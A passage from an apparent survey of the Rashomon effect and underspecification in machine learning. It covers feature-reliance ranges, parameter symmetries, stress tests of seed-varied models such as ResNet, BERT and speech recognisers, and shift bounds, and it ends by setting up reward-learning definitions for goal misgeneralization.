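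Parikh argues that partial identification is the Rashomon effect with ε = 0 and unlimited data, because every value in the identified set fits the observations equally well. This is right if the hypothesis class consists of causal models and the loss measures how well each reproduces the observed distribution. If the models are predictors, however, the pump example contains no multiplicity, because both predict that the lamp will match the pump. McCormick therefore treats the two problems as distinct. He adds that a Rashomon set can shrink when the analyst changes the class or adds regularization, whereas rival mechanisms remain even when the distribution is known exactly. But an analyst can also rule out mechanisms by assumption, and McCormick recommends doing so openly, which weakens the contrast.

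His other remedy is different data. In one experiment, he trained 60 neural networks on pea crosses like Gregor Mendel's and kept those with nearly the best test performance. He then used them to predict the offspring of a cross between round yellow and wrinkled green peas that should produce four types equally often. Networks trained without information about the type of cross gave round yellow offspring a probability of nearly one half on average. When the training data included labelled crosses of this kind, the average probabilities for the four types were between 24% and 26%.

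### Inputs that never occur

Unlimited data can also leave a predictor undetermined if some inputs never occur. Suppose a hospital's ear and forehead readings never differ by more than 1 °C. Let f be any function that turns the two readings into a risk of infection. Draw a small disc around an ear reading of 39 °C and a forehead reading of 37 °C, and add to f a smooth bump of any height that is zero outside the disc. The new function matches f on every patient the hospital will ever record. McCormick uses this argument for data that lie on a thin surface within a larger space of inputs, which he considers typical of datasets with many variables.

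The argument works only if the class allows local changes of this kind. A linear function cannot change in one region without changing elsewhere, so its values for readings that differ by up to 1 °C determine its values everywhere. The class then determines the predictions for unseen inputs, and these cannot be checked against data from the hospital.

Some inputs are missing from a dataset only because the sample is small, while others never occur in the source. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) counts the two cases separately. Suppose a noise-free yes-or-no rule depends on three yes-or-no symptoms, which gives eight combinations, and the records so far contain five of them. The records do not determine the answers for the other three, so 2³ = 8 rules fit perfectly. If two of the missing combinations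 are rare and the third never occurs, more records will eventually narrow the eight rules to two, but no further. Held-out tests cannot distinguish between those two rules because the test data come from the same source as the records.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from observation. They measure error as the share of possible interventions whose outcome a model predicts wrongly. In the worst case, the expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. More data reduce this bound only if they include combinations that were missing.

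In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked digit size, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour gave the same answers. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from them. More images of the original kind could not have revealed these disagreements.

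### Many weights for one function

Neural networks have another kind of multiplicity that no amount of data removes, although much of it is harmless. Swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the weights but not the output, so a layer of k units has k! equivalent orderings. If the units use the tanh function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged too. A layer of ten such units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. Other symmetries are continuous, such as the rescaling of weights described earlier. In the attention layers of language models, any invertible change to the matrix that produces "queries" can be cancelled by a matching change to the one that produces "keys".

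Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish symmetries that preserve a network's output for every input from those that preserve it only on particular data, or preserve only the average loss over a distribution. Two networks related by a symmetry that holds only on the training data can make conflicting predictions on other inputs, which is impossible if the symmetry holds for every input.

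These symmetries also complicate claims about flatness. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance without raising the loss. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that part of this flatness comes from how the network represents a function, not from the function itself. It proposes studying the loss after merging each set of equivalent weight settings into one point.

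### Connected regions of low loss

In 2018 two groups found that separately trained networks can be connected by curved paths along which the loss stays almost constant, a property called mode connectivity. Researchers had previously pictured these networks as lying in isolated valleys, because the loss often rises steeply on the straight line between them. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) reports that a path may need only two straight segments. It proves that such paths exist between networks that still perform well when some of their units are switched off, but also constructs a two-layer network whose good solutions are not all connected.

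Symmetry explains part of this. Zhao and colleagues note that a continuous symmetry joins equivalent settings by a path of exactly constant loss. They also cite evidence that the loss on the straight line between two networks behaves better once researchers remove the effects of reordering and rescaling. But if symmetry were the whole explanation, every network on the path would make the same predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) followed a low-loss path between two image classifiers and found that the two still computed different functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also stresses that networks along these paths make different predictions on test cases.

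Connected regions can therefore contain real predictive multiplicity. It is less clear whether it would remain with unlimited data. When two networks disagree about an ordinary test image, at most one is right, so adding many such images to the training set might raise the loss along part of the path, but disagreement about inputs that never occur would remain.

### How volume depends on the tolerance

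Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how much room there is around a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The loss here is the true risk, so this room remains however much data the analyst collects. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and it determines how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. The whole number m is called the multiplicity of λ, which is unrelated to predictive multiplicity. When m = 1, doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^λ. A larger m adds a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

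In a regular model, where every change of parameters alters the predictions, λ is half the number of parameters and m = 1. Ridge regression is an example, since the volume of its ellipsoid is proportional to ε^(p/2) for p weights. Most models in machine learning are singular, meaning that at some settings certain changes have no first-order effect on the predictions, and their λ can be much smaller. *Patterning* (2026) informally describes a low λ as meaning that the parameters can vary in many directions without raising the loss much.

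Two losses on the unit square, where a and b each run from 0 to 1, show how large the difference can be. For the loss a² + b², the settings with loss below ε form a quarter disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The loss a²b² is below ε where ab < √ε, a region along both axes. Its area is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area where a² + b² < ε | Area where a²b² < ε |
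|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.008 |

At ε = 0.0001, the second region is about 700 times as large as the first. But suppose a²b² is the loss of the model f(x) = abx, where the correct answer is always 0 and x² averages 1. The model's predictions depend only on the product ab, which is below 0.01 throughout the region. The good settings fill more than 5% of the square, but they are all nearly the same function, since at x = 1 they all predict between 0 and 0.01.

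Now suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂, x₂ is always 0 in the data, the correct answer is again 0, and x₁² averages 1. The loss is a², and the good settings are those with a < 0.01 and any b. Their area is only 0.01, less than a fifth of the area for abx. But if x₂ is 1 in a new input, their predictions range from 0 to more than 1. Both models have λ = 1/2, so we cannot use the learning coefficient to tell the harmless case from the serious one.

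## Models that predict alike for different reasons

Two models can agree on every recorded case while using different inputs, as the hospital's ear-only and forehead-only rules would if the ten disputed patients were left out of the records. Ambiguity and discrepancy measure only differences in predictions, so researchers also measure how much a model relies on each input.

### Model class reliance

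Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature. They give each case the feature's value from another case, leave the rest of the record alone, and average the loss over all such swaps. Then

model reliance = loss after scrambling / original loss

Scrambling a feature's values breaks its link to the outcome but keeps its overall distribution. A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss.

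Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

MCR(ε) = [min over f ∈ R(ε) of MR(f), max over f ∈ R(ε) of MR(f)]

where MR(f) is the reliance of model f on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it at little cost. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class needs it.

A common alternative is to retrain without the feature and measure how much accuracy falls. This tests whether other features can replace it, not whether a particular model uses it. The hospital would lose almost no accuracy by retraining without the ear reading, even though its ear-only rule depends entirely on that reading.

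Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the tool, so they fitted their own models to the scores it had given 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models that predicted the scores well, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in the scores. This conclusion assumes that their class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot check. They also warn that prior convictions can act as a stand-in for race.

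### Two correlated readings

Suppose the hospital predicts the severity of an infection with a linear model, a × ear + b × forehead. All three variables are standardized, the two readings have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with severity. For squared error, Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models becomes

reliance on the ear reading = 1 + 2a(0.8 − 0.99b) / L

where L is the model's loss. Three models give these results:

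| Model | a | b | Loss | Reliance on ear | Reliance on forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.360 | 4.56 | 1.00 |
| Best model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Forehead only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 1.00 | 4.56 |

With a tolerance of 0.004, about 1% of the best loss, all three models belong to the Rashomon set. Model class reliance then runs from 1.0 to about 5.0 for each reading. The model at the upper end of each range puts a small negative weight on the other reading. Yet the predictions of the ear-only and forehead-only models typically differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations of severity.

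The range is so wide partly because scrambling creates pairs of readings that no real patient would have. It raises the standard deviation of the gap between a patient's two standardized readings from 0.14 to 1.41. The ear-only model's reliance of 4.56 therefore describes how it would perform if the two readings became unrelated.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version that avoids impossible combinations by swapping ear readings only between patients with the same forehead reading. If the variables are jointly normal, the ear-only model's reliance on the ear reading falls from 4.56 to 1.04. The model depends heavily on the ear reading, but hardly at all on information that only the ear reading contains. The conditional version is harder to estimate because exact matches are rare when features are continuous or numerous.

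### The FICO comparison

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven types of model that predict loan default from 23 features of a person's credit history, using a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Six of the seven had average test accuracies between 72.0% and 73.8%, and the seventh, a random forest, had 69.7%. The differences among the six are small, since accuracy varied by about two to three percentage points across the ten test samples. For four of the six, the paper also measures reliance on three features: a risk score from an outside agency, the number of credit inquiries in the past six months, and the revolving balance as a share of the credit limit.

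| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent inquiries | Revolving balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the revolving balance raises the logistic regression's loss by 23% but leaves the additive model's loss unchanged. An analyst who fitted only one of these models could easily mistake the feature it relies on most for the main cause of default.

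However, the comparison does not show that the models predict alike. Given their error rates, the boosted trees and the additive model could in principle disagree about up to 54% of applicants. The models may rely on different features partly because they make different predictions and partly because they reach the same predictions in different ways. The outside score probably summarizes much of the same credit history as the other two features, so models could get similar information from different columns.

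*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two good models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful (it matches what each model relies on), stable (it is the same for every good model) and complete (it orders every pair of features). If one good model relies more on the ear reading and another relies more on the forehead reading, a faithful and complete ranking must put ear first for one and forehead first for the other, so it cannot be stable. The paper checks the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Allowing ties removes the contradiction, and a tie also describes the two thermometers more accurately.

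### When an important variable is missing

A feature's importance also depends on which other features are available. In the FICO data, the share of a person's accounts that carry a balance looks important when it is the only feature. Once the analyst adds others, its range of importance includes zero. The outside risk score remains important to every near-optimal model, but the dataset lacks facts such as income, which might have made the score unnecessary.

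*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* gives bounds that allow for such omissions. Suppose the ideal model would use income. Fixing income at one level, such as low, turns it into a sub-model that uses only the recorded features, and there is one sub-model for each level. The analyst assumes that every sub-model belongs to the hypothesis class and has a loss below some limit when applied to all applicants. All the sub-models then lie in the set of models below that limit, which the analyst can estimate from the recorded data. The bounds on the feature's importance to the ideal model are

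[lowest importance in the set − τ − α, highest importance in the set + τ + α]

Here importance is the rise in loss after scrambling a feature, measured as a difference instead of a ratio. The margin α allows for sampling error, and τ allows for the fact that a sub-model may rely on a feature more for the people it describes than for everyone else.

The best decision tree for the FICO data has an error rate of 29%. If the limit on the sub-models' error rate is 32% or more, the bounds on the outside score's importance include zero, even with τ = 0. The paper concludes that other features could easily replace the score. That conclusion is too strong, because the score may not be replaceable even when the bounds include zero, and nobody has identified the replacement. Researchers also cannot determine the limit or τ from the data. In tests on partly artificial data, the bounds contained the true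 importance at least as often as claimed, but the researchers had used the correct values of both.

### Policies that behave identically

Isolating differences in what models rely on requires models that behave identically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, obtained such models using policies, which are rules that choose an action in each state of an environment. In their environment, a small simulated city, a taxi must complete five passenger trips before it runs out of fuel. They used a program called Storm to compute an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

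Passengers appear at random, so the researchers used formal verification instead of test drives, which could only estimate how a policy behaves. Their tool begins at the starting state, looks up the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it has a complete map of the states the taxi can reach and the probability of each move. Eighty-two of the networks had identical maps and completed all five jobs with certainty. The other 18 fell into nine groups that sometimes or always failed.

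For each of the 82 policies, Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features by saliency, which measures how much a tiny change in a feature would change the network's output. The rankings differed, though often only slightly. In the 21 rankings they list, the same feature always comes first and fuel is always second or third, while the taxi's horizontal position ranges from second to fourth. They use the term "Rashomon set" only for policies that behave identically but have different rankings. This definition is much narrower than the usual one, which is based on a tolerance.

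They then took five such policies and required more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all:

| Policy | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
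| Majority vote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice among the five actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gross and colleagues conclude that a majority vote beats picking one policy at random, which is true for six and seven jobs but not for eight. With eight jobs, the vote always fails, while a random pick would succeed 4.6% of the time. A vote can do worse than a random pick because the majority can overrule the only policy that chooses correctly.

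The last row describes a "permissive" policy, which allows any action that at least one of the five would take. Its perfect score means that the allowed actions always include a successful course, but the taxi still needs a way to find it. The researchers found it by running the model checker on the new environment. The permissive policy reduces the number of states to check from 72,064 to 6,209.

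### How far attributions can be trusted

The taxi experiment shows that policies can behave identically in one environment and differently in another, but not that the saliency rankings explain the failures. Gross and colleagues did not test whether policies with the same ranking still behaved alike when the number of jobs rose, and they leave the link between attributions and particular shifts to future work.

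Two networks could also differ in saliency and still act identically in every possible state. The taxi's features are whole numbers, but saliency measures the response to changes much smaller than one. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, yet their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. The top-ranked feature in all 21 listed rankings is "done", which presumably records whether the episode has ended. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, so it cannot explain why the taxi turns north instead of east.

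Apicella and colleagues used four attribution methods to rank the input features for each network's prediction, then compared the top features of pairs of networks that had predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The researchers treat low overlap as evidence that the networks base their decisions on different features, but not as proof of different mechanisms, partly because attribution methods can disagree even about a single network.

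*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for example whether it depends on a spurious feature. The result holds for moderately flexible model classes, including neural networks. Once the analyst has a definite question, running the model on many chosen inputs can work better.

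The Predictions of the ear-only and forehead-only severity models differ by 0.8 times the gap between the standardized thermometer readings. We can therefore tell which thermometer a model uses by testing it on a made-up patient with a high ear reading and a normal forehead reading. For real patients, the choice of model doesn't affect the prediction when the standardized readings match, and affects it more the further apart they are.

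## Equally good models under a changed input distribution

Very few patients in the hospital's records have conflicting ear and forehead readings, but such patients can become common under a distribution shift, for example if the temperature check moves to a cold entrance. Models that performed equally well on the old patients may then perform very differently on the new ones, as the taxi policies of Gross and colleagues did when the number of jobs rose.

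### Underspecification and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of the training distribution P alone. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors f with about the same low expected loss L_P(f) on new cases from P. This does harm only if those predictors behave differently on a second distribution Q, from which the cases in deployment are drawn.

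In the 2022 version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues specify that a pipeline includes validation as well as training, so a developer can make a pipeline less underspecified by testing models for more properties. If the hospital also requires a model to work on patients who have just come in from the cold, the forehead-only rule will fail validation.

Nobody can inspect every predictor that a pipeline could return, so D'Amour and colleagues take a sample. They choose a property that matters in use but the held-out score does not measure, and build a "stress test" for it. They then train several copies of a model, usually changing only the random seed, check that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores, and compare them on the stress test.

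Some stress tests score a model separately on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the inputs, for example by pixelating photographs. A contrastive test changes one detail that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun, and measures how much the prediction changes.

### Telling underspecification from a shared fault

A pipeline can have a poor average score on a stress test without being underspecified. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks had what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural problem, in which high accuracy on the training distribution conflicted with good performance on unmarked lesions. An underspecified pipeline has no such conflict, because at least one of the predictors it could return does well on both the training distribution and the stress test.

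Suppose ten models trained by the same pipeline have the same held-out accuracy and average 60% on a stress test. If all ten score close to 60%, they probably share a fault. If they range from 40% to 80%, the pipeline is underspecified, and a model can score 80% on the stress test without losing held-out accuracy.

A narrow range is harder to interpret. If the hospital's procedure always splits the weight evenly between ear and forehead, every copy will lose the same amount of accuracy in cold weather, and retraining with new seeds will never produce the ear-only rule. The hospital would have to change the procedure to find out that a better rule exists.

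### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

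dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this difference but give almost no information about β and D separately. A disease that spreads quickly from people who soon recover can produce the same early curve as one that spreads slowly from people who stay infectious for weeks.

The two diseases have very different peaks. Infections stop rising when βS/N = 1/D, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of people infected at that moment:

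peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

Suppose infections grow by 0.2 per day, so they double about every three and a half days. All four of these parameter pairs fit that growth:

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 48% |

D'Amour and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to early data by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. The forecast depended on the parameters' starting values. For a city of a million people, it ranged from about 45,000 to about 480,000 simultaneous infections.

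A few more weeks of counts would help little. By the time 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.193 if D = 2 and to 0.1975 if D = 20. Ordinary reporting errors could easily hide a difference that small. Following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious would help much more, because an estimate of D also determines β.

Averaging the forecasts would not solve the problem either, because the average of the four peaks, about 24%, is not close to any of them. D'Amour makes a similar objection to averaging the members of a Rashomon set. Averaging often improves ordinary test scores, but if the members vary a lot on a stress test, the averaged model can do worse than the best of them.

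### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network for image recognition, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images.

Test scores would vary somewhat even if all the copies were equally good, because each copy happens to get slightly different images right. If a copy's errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy on n images is at most 1/(2√n). For the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test set, that is 0.0022. The spread on pixelated images is more than ten times as large, so it cannot be noise of this kind.

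The spread on the ordinary images, however, could be entirely noise. Pairs of copies gave different predictions for 16% of those images. If a share e of copies get an image wrong, the chance that one of two copies is right and the other wrong is 2e(1 − e). Two copies give different predictions whenever only one is right, so 2e(1 − e) averages at most 0.16 over all images, and e(1 − e) at most 0.08. If errors were independent across images, the standard deviation in accuracy would be at most √(0.08/50,000), or about 0.0013, which is close to what D'Amour and colleagues observed.

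Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested the same idea by training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If errors were independent, the standard deviation in accuracy would be 0.145 percentage points, and he observed 0.149. He also split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so a seed that did well on one set of images had almost no advantage on the other. But he found large and genuine differences between runs when the test images came from a different distribution, which shows that seeds can matter a lot there even when they barely affect a model's quality on the original distribution.

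Accuracy alone can understate the divergence, since two copies can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, pairs of copies gave different predictions for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

### Eye scans from a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random weights they started with at the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic using that type of camera could not have used the standard test scores to tell which network would perform well on its photographs.

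They also tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records describe the patient but also reflect hospital routine, such as when a blood test took place and which other tests the doctor ordered. The stress test altered the details about routine, and the seed affected how much the predictions changed. This matters if a hospital moves its blood tests from morning to afternoon, because the records change even though the patients' kidney function doesn't.

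If copies of one model trained with different seeds can differ substantially, a difference between single copies of two models is weaker evidence that one method is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variation to a statistical test used in medical imaging, and uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence is then needed to claim that one model is better.

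### One hundred copies of BERT

An earlier experiment produced a much wider spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model that is very small by today's standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

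A model can do well on this task by taking a shortcut and assuming that one sentence follows from another if it contains only words from the other. The shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues used a test set called HANS, which includes many such cases, where the words overlap but the right answer is no. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on the ordinary test and on the five kinds of sentence where the shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50% on those five.

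| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Across all five kinds together, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Every copy scored between 93% and 98% on sentences where the words overlap and the right answer is "yes", so any general preference for "no" must have been slight and does not by itself explain the higher scores.

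The copies also agreed closely on the ordinary test, where two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. All 100 answered 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and another 526 incorrectly. Pairwise disagreement of about 7% gave little indication that one copy would get two-thirds of the swapped sentences right while another got none.

The last row of the table appears to show a shared fault, since every copy failed almost completely on sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. But this does not prove that the training data rewarded the mistake. A model that handled passives correctly might have scored just as well on the ordinary test, and BERT's inductive bias may have kept all 100 runs from producing such a model.

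McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are weight settings that no small change would improve, and that the training procedure does not strongly favor any of them, so small differences in the starting weights or the order of the data determine which minimum a run reaches. To reduce the variation, they propose stronger inductive biases or more varied training sentences. They expect repeating the pretraining would have produced even more variation, since their copies shared almost all their initial weights.

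Later work supports the idea that the runs ended in different regions of the loss landscape. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing the 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connect them gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their scores on these sentences. One group used syntax, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The earlier work on mode connectivity found that low-loss paths can join models that make different predictions, but here the most important difference coincided with a gap between two regions.

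### A recent repeat in speech recognition

The pattern persists in newer and larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system built on a two-billion-parameter language model, training six copies on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the data order and the dropout masks.

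The copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Choosing the copy with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks would have selected the one with the highest error rate of the six on Common Voice. A version with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

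The differences affected some speakers more than others. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% interval was only 1.76 points wide. Researchers calculate it from one trained copy by resampling the test recordings, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from training.

Ginjala and colleagues also tested whether more training data would reduce the seed's effect on the gaps between demographic groups. The effect shrank when they increased the training set to 960 hours by adding more difficult recordings. It grew when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, and when they trained on the same 460 hours three times instead of once. This suggests that variety in the data matters more than quantity, but a separate experiment designed to distinguish the two was inconclusive.

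### A guarantee for small shifts

In all these experiments the inputs changed a lot. For very small shifts, a good model is certain to remain nearly as good as the best one available. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove this for any loss between 0 and 1. They assume that the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not, and they measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), here with natural logarithms. If

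KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε²/8

then every model whose true risk on P is within ε/2 of the best model's has a true risk on Q within ε of the best model's there.

The proof uses the total variation distance d between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If p and q are their densities, d = ½∫|p − q|. For any model g, the change in risk is

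L_P(g) − L_Q(g) = ∫ (loss of g − ½)(p − q)

Subtracting ½ from the loss does not change the integral, because p and q both integrate to 1. The first bracket lies between −½ and ½. The integral therefore lies between −d and d, so no model's risk can change by more than d.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that d ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2). With the assumed limit on the divergence, d is at most √(ε²/16) = ε/4.

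Now let f be a model within ε/2 of the best on P, and let f_P and f_Q be the best models on P and Q. Then

L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + d

≤ L_P(f_P) + ε/2 + d

≤ L_P(f_Q) + ε/2 + d

≤ L_Q(f_Q) + ε/2 + 2d

≤ L_Q(f_Q) + ε

The first and fourth lines hold because no risk changes by more than d. The second holds because f is within ε/2 of the best model on P, the third because no model beats f_P on P, and the last because d is at most ε/4.

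Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets under 0-1 loss. If at most K of n records change, every model in the old Rashomon set is also in the new one, provided the tolerance is raised by 2K/n. This is because each changed record can shift the model's error rate and the benchmark's error rate by at most 1/n each. If ten of the hospital's 1,000 records changed, raising the tolerance by two percentage points would be enough to keep every model in the set.

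### How small the shift must be

With ε = 0.05, the divergence may be at most about 0.0003. Suppose a model's only input is a patient's age, and ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²), so the theorem allows the average age to change by at most half a year.

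It allows almost no inputs of a new kind. If a share s of the cases in Q never occur in P, and the rest follow P, the divergence is −ln(1 − s), which is close to s when s is small. New kinds of input can therefore make up only about 0.03% of cases. If some inputs in P never occur in Q, the divergence is infinite, however rare those inputs were in P.

Part of this strictness comes from the choice of divergence. The proof needs only d ≤ ε/4, which would allow 1.25% of cases to be new or to disappear. Even under this weaker condition, the theorem does not cover the stress tests, because heavily pixelated photographs hardly ever occur among ordinary ones and d is therefore close to 1.

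### Why near-optimal models can still disagree

The theorem concerns how often a model is wrong, not which cases it gets wrong. Under 0-1 loss, the difference between two models' error rates is at most the share of cases on which they disagree. Hsu and colleagues use this to show that a model can withstand an attack that fools another model only if the two disagree often enough on the attacked inputs. However, frequent disagreement does not guarantee different error rates. In the 100-point example, any two of the four tied classifiers have equal error rates but disagree on about half the points.

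A small shift does not remove such conflicts. Two models either agree or disagree on each case, so the first step of the proof applies to their rate of disagreement as well as to their losses. If two models disagree on 17% of cases before a shift that the theorem covers with ε = 0.05, they disagree on between 15.75% and 18.25% of cases afterwards.

Even a small increase can matter if it is concentrated among a few people. Suppose a hospital sees 100,000 patients a year, and 30 of them begin to arrive with a condition that never appeared in its records. This change is within the theorem's limit for ε = 0.05. Two models that agreed about every earlier patient could give opposite answers for all 30, and both would remain near-optimal because 30 errors add only 0.03 percentage points to an error rate.

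## From many models to many objectives: the formal correspondence

Two policies can perform equally well in training and then behave differently in a new environment, just as two hospital models can agree about every earlier patient and disagree about patients with a new condition. Researchers call one form of this failure goal misgeneralization. Definitions of goal misgeneralization refer to goals, whereas a Rashomon set contains models, so comparing the two ideas requires relating goals to models.

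### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write R(s, a, s′) for the reward the agent receives for such a step. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

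return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

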